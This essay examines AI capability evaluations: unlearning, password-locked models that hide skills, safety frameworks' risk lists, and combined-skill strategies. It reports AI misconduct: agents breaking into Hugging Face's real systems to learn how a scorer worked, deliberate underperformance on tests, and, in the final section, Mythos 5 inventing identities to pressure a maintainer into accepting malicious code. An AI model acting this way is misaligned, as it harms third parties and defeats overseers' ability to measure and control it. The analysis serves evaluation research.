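Developers can try to make a trained model unlearn something. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest unlearning methods. Circuit breaking adds small sets of weights to the model and trains them to keep its internal activity unchanged on harmless text, but to move that activity in a direction unrelated to the original on harmful text, which scrambles the processing. A variant also disturbs the model's internal activity during training in ways meant to bring out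 the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to resist.

These methods take much less compute than training a new model, but further training can quickly undo them. One explanation, from Jain and colleagues (2023), is that later training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a skill and leaves the skill itself in place. If so, a model may still have a dangerous skill after unlearning, even when every test suggests the skill is gone. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, likewise note growing evidence that many unlearning methods hide skills that people can still bring out.

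Gradient routing is instead meant to control where in the network a skill develops. During training, text labelled as dangerous can change only a reserved group of weights, which the developer later deletes. The developer can also keep a complete copy for vetted users, so one training run produces two models. In principle, the method could tolerate some missed labels if the model also came to rely mainly on the reserved weights for unlabelled dangerous text. It should work best when a skill needs few weights outside the reserved group. If a skill is mostly ordinary reasoning applied to a bad purpose, deleting those weights would leave nearly all of it intact.

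### Why facts may be easier to remove than skills

Dangerous knowledge is probably easier to separate from general ability than dangerous skill is. A laboratory finding may appear in only a few documents, and a model that has never read them can't easily deduce the finding, because it depends on what happened in an experiment. Most other tasks don't require the finding.

Planning a long task and finding an error in a program are different, because a model practises these skills on a great deal of harmless material and uses them nearly everywhere. To remove the ability to find security flaws, a developer might have to remove much of the ability to read code closely, which is what most programmers pay for. Carlini and colleagues observed that patching and exploiting improved together, which fits this well.

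O'Brien and colleagues provide more direct evidence: when they put dangerous information in a filtered model's prompt, as a search tool might, the model could still use it. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read a technical passage and apply it. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent the model from using the information, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt.

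A filtered model may be unable to help with a weapon on its own but able to help when given a web browser and a few papers. Filtering still makes misuse harder, because an attacker must know which papers to look for and recognise a good one, and novices often can't. But an inability argument for such a model has to consider what users can find and which tools they connect, as well as the model itself.

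The comparison between biology and cyber is still unfair in one respect, because O'Brien and colleagues removed the relevant biology text, while Anthropic says only that it avoided training on cyber tasks, a much milder step. If a developer removed every account of how browser exploits work, a model might write far fewer of them, because writing exploits also depends on specialised facts. Opus 5 is good at finding flaws but weaker at exploiting them, which is at least compatible with this. A fair test would filter security and biology texts equally strictly from the same training data, then compare how far each set of skills fell.

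For now, separation seems likely to work best for harmful strategies limited by rare knowledge, and worst for those limited by persistence, planning or general programming. Many real strategies will need both rare knowledge and general skills, so a developer might successfully remove the facts and still have to consider how easily the user could supply them.

### Skills that a model hides

A low score in one domain and high scores everywhere else could mean that the developer has separated the skill from general ability, or that the model has the skill but does not show it. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately built models of the second kind to find out whether evaluators could recover the missing performance. The work is now dated and used models of about 7 billion parameters, but it still demonstrates the problem clearly.

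The researchers trained each model to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, and called these models password-locked. An evaluator without the password would see only the weak performance. The tasks included programming, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and the MMLU exam. The researchers then trained the locked models on correct worked answers, without using the password, and measured how much ability returned.

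For tasks with long answers, training on a single demonstration usually restored most of the hidden performance, while MMLU, a multiple-choice test, needed a few hundred. Long answers contain more information, and a model can't memorise them as easily as a choice among four options.

The researchers also tested whether training in one area would restore ability in others. Training on 512 demonstrations from one group of mathematics topics, or from one level of difficulty, restored performance across the whole mathematics set about as well as training on demonstrations from the full set. For a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one also helped restore the other. On MMLU, recovery was usually good but varied with the subjects used for the demonstrations. Some of this transfer occurred even when the researchers gave each domain its own password.

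The mathematics result is less surprising than it looks, because a handful of demonstrations had already been enough for the full set. Transfer between more distant subjects is more interesting. The researchers suggest that the models may have treated giving correct answers as one general behaviour, more than as a separate one for each subject. If so, hidden skills can be easier to recover together than one would expect from their subject labels.

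That would help evaluators, who prefer not to train a model on dangerous tasks. They might train it on harmless biology problems and expect hidden skill at dangerous ones to return as well. But another result showed that training on demonstrations was not very effective when they came from a domain where the model had never hidden its ability. A model that underperformed only on dangerous biology might already be doing its best at mathematics and ordinary biology, so good answers in those subjects would not teach it to do its best at dangerous biology. Evaluators would then need demonstrations from the domain where the model underperforms, and they may not know its boundaries.

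The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. Demonstrations from a weaker model improved the locked model but often left it well below its real ability, however many it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues considered this a weakness in Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. They also found that rewarding correct answers, without demonstrating any, restored most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors, provided that the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself. In mathematics, it succeeded too rarely for there to be enough correct answers to reward.

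A stronger model might also recognise a test and underperform without having been trained to. Anthropic's automated monitoring of Opus 5 found no deliberate underperformance on evaluations, but the company reports that the model often seemed to recognise tests, though less often than some other recent models. The monitoring result is reassuring only to the extent that monitoring can detect underperformance. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that skills hidden without deliberate training could depend on context in more complicated ways than password-locked skills do, and could respond less readily to training.

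### Telling a hidden skill from a missing one

The removal experiments and the password-locked models suggest a rough way to tell a hidden skill from a missing one. If a skill returns after a little training, the model probably had it all along, whereas a skill that stays weak after a lot of good training was more likely missing.

| Model | What the researchers had done to the skill | Later training | Result |
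|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, long answers | Hidden it | Often one demonstration | Most of the performance returned |
| Password-locked, MMLU | Hidden it | A few hundred demonstrations | Most of the performance returned |
| Safeguards added after training | Suppressed it | Several hundred steps or fewer | The safeguards failed |
| Filtered models | Removed much of the text that teaches it | 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens | Substantial resistance |

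The rows are not strictly comparable, because one step can include many examples and the subjects differ. But the gap between one demonstration and 300 million tokens is so large that the difference in units hardly matters.

The middle of the range is harder to interpret. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't tell whether training brought out a skill or taught it again. They also trained very small models on a toy task and locked some of them from the start of training. These needed two to four times as many examples to recover as models locked later. Slow recovery can therefore mean that a model never had the skill or that the skill was locked early in training.

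If anyone can download and train a model, and a few hundred examples would give it a dangerous skill, the developer deciding whether to release it has to plan for that skill whether it was hidden or easy to learn. The distinction matters more for a model behind a company's own interface, where users can't retrain it but a prompt that evaluators never tried could bring out a hidden skill.

The method is also weakest in dangerous domains, where evaluators need it most. It depends on good demonstrations, or at least on being able to recognise a correct answer, and few people in these domains can write good demonstrations or should share them. If a model's hidden skill exceeds that of the demonstrators, training may raise its performance only to about their level, which evaluators could mistake for the model's limit.

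## Whether harmful strategies are confined to a few domains

The experiments described so far all concern skills that someone had already decided to test. The confinement assumption would allow evaluators to leave skills in other domains untested. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, starts from the similar belief that only a "limited number" of AI capabilities could lead to severe harm in new ways. OpenAI doesn't argue for this belief, and other developers have drawn up somewhat different lists of such capabilities.

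### The domains on current lists

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve companies had published safety policies by late 2025 and lists capability thresholds among the elements the policies share. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build most of the leading models, have all revised theirs. OpenAI's current policy is its second version, published in April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026, when the company added "tracked" capability levels in some domains to its existing "critical" levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July.

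Developers of the most powerful models can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the Code and a similar Californian law. The company still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

| Text | What it covers | Provision for other risks |
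|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Tracked: biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement. Under research: long-range autonomy, self-replication, hiding ability in tests, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological weapons | OpenAI reviews the categories periodically and when it learns something significant |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research, reasoning that could help a model escape control | A risk-identification step in the company's process |
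| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage by a model, automated research | Risk reports, with provision for external review |
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN weapons, cyber, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | The same four as the EU Code | A general risk assessment that draws on outside experts |

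The EU Code contains the clearest duty to look for risks beyond the four it names. A signatory must consider harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and identify which risks of these kinds its model could create. OpenAI's document for the Code describes a broad assessment process, but the process currently ends with only the four named risks. Perhaps the company searched thoroughly and found no others. A list of the risks it considered and rejected would help outsiders judge how far the search went.

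### How companies chose their domains

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Evaluators can measure the capability with tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
3. The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
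4. The outcome is new, in the sense that nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. The harm is immediate once it happens, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

These criteria are sensible for deciding which tests to fund, but a list chosen this way can't support the confinement assumption. The second criterion excludes dangers that are hard to measure, and the fifth excludes those that build up slowly and could be corrected if people noticed in time. OpenAI moved self-replication and long-range autonomy to its research list because the threat models were not yet mature enough, but being hard to test doesn't make a strategy that depends on one of these skills less dangerous.

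Cohere, a Canadian developer, goes further and leaves out autonomy and self-replication altogether because, it says, the methods used to study them are immature. That may be true, but weak research leaves the size of a danger unknown, and an inability argument needs evidence that the danger is small.

The list also depends on how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while its Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Many more strategies can reach the lower threshold. For example, an arsonist could kill fifty people without any skill in biology or cyberattack. The claim that harmful strategies are confined to a few domains might hold for disasters that kill a million people and fail badly for those that kill fifty, so a developer who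 relies on it has to say how severe a harm it covers.

Meta instead starts by listing the catastrophes it wants to prevent, such as a fully automated attack on a well-protected corporate network. It then maps the causal paths that could lead to each one and identifies the skills that would make those paths possible. This approach suits the confinement assumption better because evaluators have to ask what each catastrophe requires. But it can still miss dangerous skills if Meta overlooks a catastrophe or a path to one.

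In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the policies of all twelve companies. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest standard), with 25% for partial treatment and 50% for moderate treatment. Vague promises such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. Two researchers scored the policies first, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The overall score is a weighted average in which four areas count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

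Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four domains. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left other risks out. No company scored above 10% for finding previously unknown risks. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned tests for "emerging risks". None of them described a process for finding new domains.

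The overall percentages depend on the researchers' weights and on a deliberately demanding standard, so a median of 18% doesn't mean that companies manage 18% of the risk. The researchers also scored only what companies had committed to in these policies, so a company that searches widely without promising to would get no credit. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, outside its policy. The comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company substantially rewrote in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes.

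The near-zero scores for unknown risks are more robust than the totals, because it is fairly easy to check whether a policy commits to looking for them. A company that never searches outside its list would not find out what it had missed, so the policies offer almost no evidence that the lists are complete, although the low scores don't show that any domain is missing.

At the time of the comparison, some developers had published no list. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, had promised a policy but not produced one, and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. Both have since released open-weight models that got partway through AISI's simulated corporate network.

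### Where the lists disagree

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations. Google DeepMind's framework and the EU Code both include harmful manipulation, so OpenAI had to return to the subject in its Frontier Governance Framework, but it calls its approach exploratory and has set no capability levels.

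OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release is a better defence against manipulation than testing before it. This is plausible for influence operations, which may involve thousands of accounts whose messages look innocent one by one. A test of a single conversation would not reveal the pattern. Monitoring helps much less if someone runs the model on their own computers. It might also miss the adviser in the earlier example, which talked a few senior managers into weaker safety testing.

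The confinement assumption fails if even one harmful strategy depends on persuasion and needs no skill from the tested domains, whether or not persuasion can cause severe harm by itself. OpenAI seems to accept that persuasion can be an important part of a strategy, since its definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information).

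Loss of control is harder to place on a list because it is an outcome, and many different skills could contribute to it. Google DeepMind looks at AI research and at a model's ability to reason about how to get around its overseers. OpenAI splits the problem into AI self-improvement, which it tracks, and several research categories. In its Frontier Governance Framework it describes three tiers:

| Tier | Work | Deception |
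|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably does complex tasks with several steps, below expert level | Only in narrow cases with heavy prompting |
| 2 | Roughly equals a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Reliably evades several methods of detection |
| 3 | Beats the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |

OpenAI regards all of these tiers except self-improvement as exploratory. The middle column comes close to describing general ability, which creates a dilemma for anyone relying on confinement. If the list of domains is short, such as biology and cyber, a developer may be able to show that a model is weak in all of them, but it is hard to believe that every harmful strategy needs one of them. If the list also includes planning and long independent work, confinement is much easier to believe, because most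 strategies for an autonomous system would need those skills. But customers pay for a model that can plan and work independently, so the developer can no longer argue that it lacks them.

A limit on general ability would avoid the need for a list of dangerous domains, because it would apply whether the danger came from biology, persuasion or something nobody had listed. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI moved in this direction in November 2026 with *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as a starting point for shared standards.

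### Bostrom's six superpowers

The disagreement over what belongs on the list predates language models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers", each a group of tasks at which an AI might greatly outperform people and so gain a strategic advantage. He was considering how a superintelligent system might take control of the world and had no particular test in mind.

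| Superpower | What it covers | Closest category today |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI systems, including itself | AI self-improvement or AI research |
| Strategising | Planning, forecasting and overcoming intelligent opposition | OpenAI's long-range autonomy, under research |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Harmful manipulation, for Google DeepMind and the EU |
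| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Cyber, on most lists |
| Technology research | Designing new technologies, including weapons | Biology, chemistry and other weapons, in part |
| Economic productivity | Earning money through useful intellectual work | None of its own, though OpenAI mentions acquiring resources under self-replication |

Current lists cover hacking, AI research and some weapons best. Those are also the areas where evaluators can write a task with a clear right answer, which fits OpenAI's requirement that a tracked capability be measurable. Strategising and earning money are harder to treat as dangerous, because companies want models that can do both. Bostrom thought that a system good enough at improving itself could acquire the other five skills. If he was right, low scores in those areas would be only temporarily reassuring about such a system.

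His list is no better proof than the modern ones that harmful strategies are confined to a few domains. One philosopher chose the six domains, and they are so broad that almost any strategy would fall under at least one. OpenAI's tiers raise the same dilemma. A list that includes "economic productivity" leaves out very little, so it can't support an inability argument for any commercially useful model.

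### The case for confinement

Most harmful acts don't scale. To kill thousands of people or destroy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of property, an attacker usually needs something that spreads by itself, such as a pathogen or malware, a weapon built for mass killing, or access to a system that very many people depend on. These are specialised, and many imaginable attacks fail for lack of them. For example, OpenAI points out that making a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, so a clever model alone would be of limited help to an attacker. On this view, there are only a few routes to catastrophe, and the tested domains cover those where AI could make the largest difference.

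The main reply is that an AI system can supply the scale itself. If thousands of companies use the same model to write their software, it could add a subtle weakness to all of their code without being an exceptional hacker. Anthropic's sabotage category is meant for such risks, in which much of the danger comes from how far people rely on a model and what they allow it to access. A defender of confinement can answer that sabotage still takes programming skill and the ability to deceive reviewers, and that evaluators could add both to the list. That may be true, but it leads back to the dilemma about broad lists, because a model that can't program well would have little opportunity for sabotage.

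Another argument is that if specialists in every relevant field helped write the threat models, they would be unlikely to miss an entire category of catastrophe. Governments and universities have studied biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure for decades, so the dangerous routes in those fields are reasonably well known. OpenAI consults independent specialists and the US government when it decides which capabilities to track.

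However, this expertise is organised by field. A virologist can say which laboratory skills an attack with a virus would need, and may be able to say with some confidence that there is no easier way. No one has comparable expertise in "everything outside biology and cyber". It is therefore much easier for specialists to support the claim that evaluators have covered a domain well than the claim that no other domain contains harmful strategies, which is the claim confinement depends on.

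The best argument that harmful strategies are confined to a few domains applies only when a person is misusing the model. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish this case from autonomy, the harder case. A human attacker has to think of a strategy, understand it and be confident enough in it to spend time and money. This rules out many strategies that are possible in principle, and evaluators who know how attackers work can cover most of the rest.

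But an attacker can also ask the model for ideas. Attackers are then limited to what a person and a model can find together, and that grows as models improve. Before release, evaluators can ask the same questions of a version of the model that doesn't refuse. They will have less time than the attackers, though probably better specialists to judge the answers. So the argument still works fairly well for models that mainly repeat known methods, and less well for models that produce good new ones.

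OpenAI's thresholds follow this change. In biology and chemistry, its "high" level covers helping novices make *known* threats, while its "critical" level includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new one. The critical level in cyber also includes new strategies against well-defended targets. Experts' knowledge of past threats is a good guide to the high level but a poorer one to the critical level. Still, a new pathogen is a biological threat and a new way of breaking into a network is a cyber threat, so neither would be a counterexample to the claim that harmful strategies are confined to a few domains.

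### The case against confinement

An autonomous system could use a harmful strategy without anyone understanding it or even knowing that it exists. The system can also try many small actions and keep the ones that work. Evaluators would have to anticipate strategies that people have never had a reason to consider. For example, a strategy that takes ten thousand hours of tedious correspondence would be useless to a terrorist, but not necessarily to a system that can run thousands of copies of itself.

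In at least one case, agents took a route their developer had not planned for. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face's real systems. As Constantin reported, OpenAI rewrote its policy after the breach. METR investigated the incident and concluded in August that the main aim seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The target and purpose were unexpected, but the agents used ordinary cyber skills, from a domain that OpenAI tracks.

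This case is therefore compatible with the view that harmful strategies are confined to a few domains, but it supports that view only weakly. Agents in a cyber evaluation have cyber tools and cyber tasks, so it isn't surprising that they used cyber skills. A system working as a company's financial adviser would have other opportunities, and the people around it might not recognise a harmful strategy as easily as they would a break-in.

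People who think harmful strategies are confined to a few domains reply that even an autonomous system has to act through the physical world and existing institutions. It will face the same obstacles as people, they argue, and will often need a bottleneck skill that evaluators already test to get past them. This argument is reasonable for killing people with a pathogen, which requires some biology. It is less convincing for gaining control of institutions. A system could do that by breaking into computers, but also by giving advice that people come to trust, by earning money, or by doing so much of an organisation's work that nobody else can run it.

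Harms that build up gradually pose a different challenge, because there may be no dangerous skill to test. Suppose many organisations let AI systems make more and more of their decisions, until people can no longer correct mistakes that the systems share. Each system might be moderately good at ordinary office work and poor at biology and cyber. The damage could eventually be enormous without any system crossing a capability threshold on the current lists.

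One answer is that a gradual loss of competence is not a counterexample, because the confinement assumption is only about harmful strategies and such a loss may involve none. A developer can fairly limit an inability argument in this way, but can then conclude only that the model can't carry out a catastrophic strategy in the listed domains. Shortening this to "the model is safe" would be misleading.

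The answer doesn't work for gradual harms that someone intends. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) discusses the argument that power is widely distributed today partly because governments and companies need people's work, thinking and consent. Workers can strike and officials can refuse an order. A ruler who replaced most officials with AI systems would be free of that check. This strategy could have severe and lasting results, yet the systems would only need to be competent at reading files, writing reports and following orders.

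This looks like a counterexample to confinement, at least if severe harm includes the loss of political freedom. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage as severe harm, so the ruler's success would not necessarily qualify. Defenders of confinement can add that the strategy takes years, needs many people's cooperation at the start and happens in public view, which gives others a chance to resist. Those are good reasons to think that society could prevent it, but not that the model lacks the necessary skills, so they support a different safety argument from the one that capability evaluations provide.

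More capability tests would not help much in this case either, because we already know that every useful model can write reports and follow orders. OpenAI's view that some risks need responses from society is debatable for persuasion, but it seems right here.

### How widely specialists spread their concern

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. The experts judged 24 risks from a catalogue that combines 74 earlier lists.

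For most questions, the experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy. The experts did this once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

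Without new measures, the average estimate for a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, without new measures:

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
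| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

All the experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and the loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If the experts had chosen at random, 12.5% would have chosen each risk. The top five risks together received about 39% of all choices, compared with 21% under random choice. The choices were somewhat concentrated, but nearly three quarters of the experts left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three, so there is clearly no consensus that the danger lies mainly in biology and cyber.

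This is evidence against the idea that specialists broadly agree with the companies' lists. It is much weaker evidence about whether harmful strategies are confined to a few domains, because the experts judged risks rather than strategies. "Centralisation of power", for example, is a result that someone might reach by cyberattack, by persuasion or by owning the best models. If every path to it required cyber skill, the experts could be right to worry about power and the developers could also be right to test only cyber. Conversely, "weapons and cyberattacks" is a single risk that covers many strategies that require very different skills.

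The categories also overlap. A model that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under weapons or under dangerous capabilities, which also includes persuasion, political strategy and AI development. Part of the spread comes from how the catalogue divides the subject. If it had split cyberattack into ten risks and combined all the social harms into one, the same opinions would have looked much more concentrated on cyberattack.

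The probability estimates also have problems. They came from specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, who rated the areas in which they worked. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good record do. They also warn that a 10% estimate for each of 18 risks doesn't mean that at least one catastrophe is very likely, because the risks are probably correlated and the experts weren't asked about the combined chance. Treating the risks as independent would give a combined chance of at least 85%.

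Finally, experts cannot vote for a strategy that nobody has thought of, so a survey could find perfect agreement about the known risks and still provide no information about the unknown ones. The experts' written reasons might be more useful to evaluators than their ratings, because a reason can describe a path to harm, and evaluators can then check which skills that path requires.

### How much untested routes could add

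Even small chances of missing individual strategies can add up, and how fast they do depends on whether the strategies become possible together. The following calculation is the author's own and uses invented numbers. Suppose 40 strategies for causing severe harm need no skill from the tested domains, and a particular system has a 1% chance of being able to carry out each one.

If the routes are independent, the chance that all 40 are closed is 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 67%, so the chance that at least one is open is about 33%. If they all open together, for instance because each needs the same level of planning ability, that chance is 1%.

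| How the 40 routes open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|
| Independently | 33% |
| In four independent groups of ten, with each group opening together | 4% |
| All together | 1% |

The average number of open routes is 0.4 in every row, so an evaluator who knew only the average could not tell the cases apart. The cases also call for different defences. When routes are independent, usually only one or two are open if any are, and it might be possible to block them once someone has found them. Routes that open together are rarely open, but when they are, all 40 are.

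The result for independent routes depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance that each route is open. If that chance is 2%, the chance that at least one route is open rises to 55%. To get this overall chance below 1%, a developer would have to show that each route had less than about one chance in 4,000 of being open. Nobody has evidence that precise about a route they have not tested, and no one knows whether there are 4, 40 or 400 routes.

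Real strategies probably fall somewhere between the extremes. The benchmark studies found a large general factor, so a system that becomes able to carry out one difficult strategy has probably also come closer to carrying out others. But each strategy also depends on particular skills and on circumstances that have little to do with the model, such as whether a certain bank checks its customers' identities properly, and these will be closer to independent across strategies.

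The general factor also affects how informative the existing tests are about untested routes. If those routes depend mainly on general ability, a model's poor results in cyber and biology are evidence that it can't use them either, and the 1% should fall. The tests would then give a developer some protection even if confinement were false. If the untested routes depend on skills unrelated to cyber and biology, the 33% stays the same however thoroughly evaluators test those two domains.

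## Strategies that combine skills from several domains

The 40 untested routes in the last calculation needed no skill from the tested domains. Many real strategies would mix tested and untested skills, with cyber skill needed for some steps and persuasion or long planning for others. Such a strategy can be easier to rule out than one within a single domain, because a missing skill in any of its domains stops it. But tests that cover each domain separately can miss it if the system has another way to do the step that evaluators expected it to fail.

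### Necessary steps and substitutes

Suppose a plan to disable a hospital's network requires an AI system to study the hospital, write a malicious program, get into the network, stay unnoticed and collect a ransom. If there is only one way in and the system lacks the skill for it, the plan fails however good the system is at the other steps. Getting in is then the bottleneck, and evaluators who establish this don't need to test the other four skills.

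The author made up the figures in this part for illustration. If the system succeeds 90% of the time at each of four steps and 5% of the time at getting in, and all five steps are independent, the whole plan succeeds 0.90<sup>4</sup> × 0.05 = 3.3% of the time. Perfecting the four strong steps would raise this only to 5%, because a plan that needs every step can't succeed more often than its weakest step.

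Now suppose the system can also try to persuade an employee to let it in, and this works half the time. Getting in fails only if both routes fail, so the step succeeds 1 − 0.95 × 0.50 = 52.5% of the time, and the plan succeeds 34% of the time. A cyber test would still give 5%, because the system's technical skill hasn't changed.

| How the system can get in | Chance of getting in | Chance that the plan succeeds |
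|---|---|---|
| One route that works 5% of the time | 5% | 3% |
| The same route and an independent one that works 50% of the time | 52.5% | 34% |
| Eleven independent routes that each work 5% of the time | 43% | 28% |
| One 5% route, with 20 independent attempts | 64% | 42% |
| No route that ever works | 0% | 0% |

The plan does almost as well with eleven poor routes as with one good substitute, although a test of any single route would look reassuring. Repeated attempts have a similar effect, so a success rate of 5% is a bottleneck only if the system gets few tries. It often will get few, since a failed break-in may alert the hospital. Repetition also doesn't help if the system fails for the same reason every time, such as lacking a fact it needs. But it is hard to tell a 5% success rate from zero, because a system that succeeds 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of failing 20 tests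 in a row.

When a skill has substitutes, evaluators can rule out the danger only if the system lacks a necessary skill on every route, so they have to know the routes. They lose the main advantage of a bottleneck, which is that it covers even strategies nobody has thought of. Calling a skill a bottleneck partly means claiming that there is no other way to do the step. Even if a virologist can rule out an easier laboratory method, someone else might do the work for the AI system, for money or because the system deceived them.

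*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that a safeguard that blocks an essential step in one pathway lowers the risk from that pathway, but that assessing the overall risk also requires examining alternative routes and weaknesses that several pathways share.

### Several moderate skills

A plan can also work without any outstanding skill. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if a model succeeded 80% of the time in any one domain. A plan has five steps, each in a different domain, and the model succeeds at each step 70% of the time. The model stays below the threshold in every domain, but the plan succeeds 0.70<sup>5</sup> = 17% of the time. If every step has a second independent route that works 70% of the time, each step succeeds 91% of the time and the plan succeeds 62% of the time.

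Such a system also responds differently to general improvement. If each of five steps has a 50% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time, like the earlier plan with one very weak step. If a new version of the model is 20 percentage points better at every step, that figure rises to 17%, but a developer who watches each domain separately would see five modest gains. A plan with a bottleneck gains little until the weak skill improves. The large general factor in benchmark scores suggests that broad improvement is common.

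*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a qualitative argument that combinations of skills matter. Its concern is with systems that can work across domains, communicate quickly, use outside tools, carry out long sequences of actions and run in very many places. No single one of these properties shows that a catastrophe would follow, but on this view a model's permissions and the number of copies in use can matter as much as its score in any domain.

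The argument is plausible but conceptual, and the paper doesn't estimate how often moderate skills would be enough. It also states that its list of properties is not a formula and that evidence for one step in a pathway is not evidence for the whole. Long plans are difficult for a moderately skilled system. If a plan has ten necessary steps and each has a 70% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds only about 3% of the time, so the argument applies best to short plans and to plans with many substitutes. Someone can also divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

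### The AISI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, an AI agent in one of AISI's cyber evaluations turned from a simulated network to real people. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, and each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

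AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 actions in total that were outside the test's scope and aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to the company's model Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
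|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, but it believes that several came close to causing it and that alert people did more to prevent it than any technical barrier.

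Most of the actions in the nine runs belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The runs are therefore not independent, and the rate of 9 in 43 is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would begin something like this on its own.

The attempt combined the cyber skill needed to prepare the code, deception, and the planning to keep both going over many steps. Google DeepMind and the EU Code treat harmful manipulation as a separate domain, while Irregular's taxonomy puts tricking people under cyberattack, so whether the attempt crossed domains depends on the list used. If deception is a separate domain, the case bears on the confinement assumption. If it is part of cyber, the case bears on the correlation assumption, because the question is then whether technical skill indicates skill at deception. Under either definition,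 a score on AISI's corporate range is no evidence about deception, since the attacker there starts inside the network.

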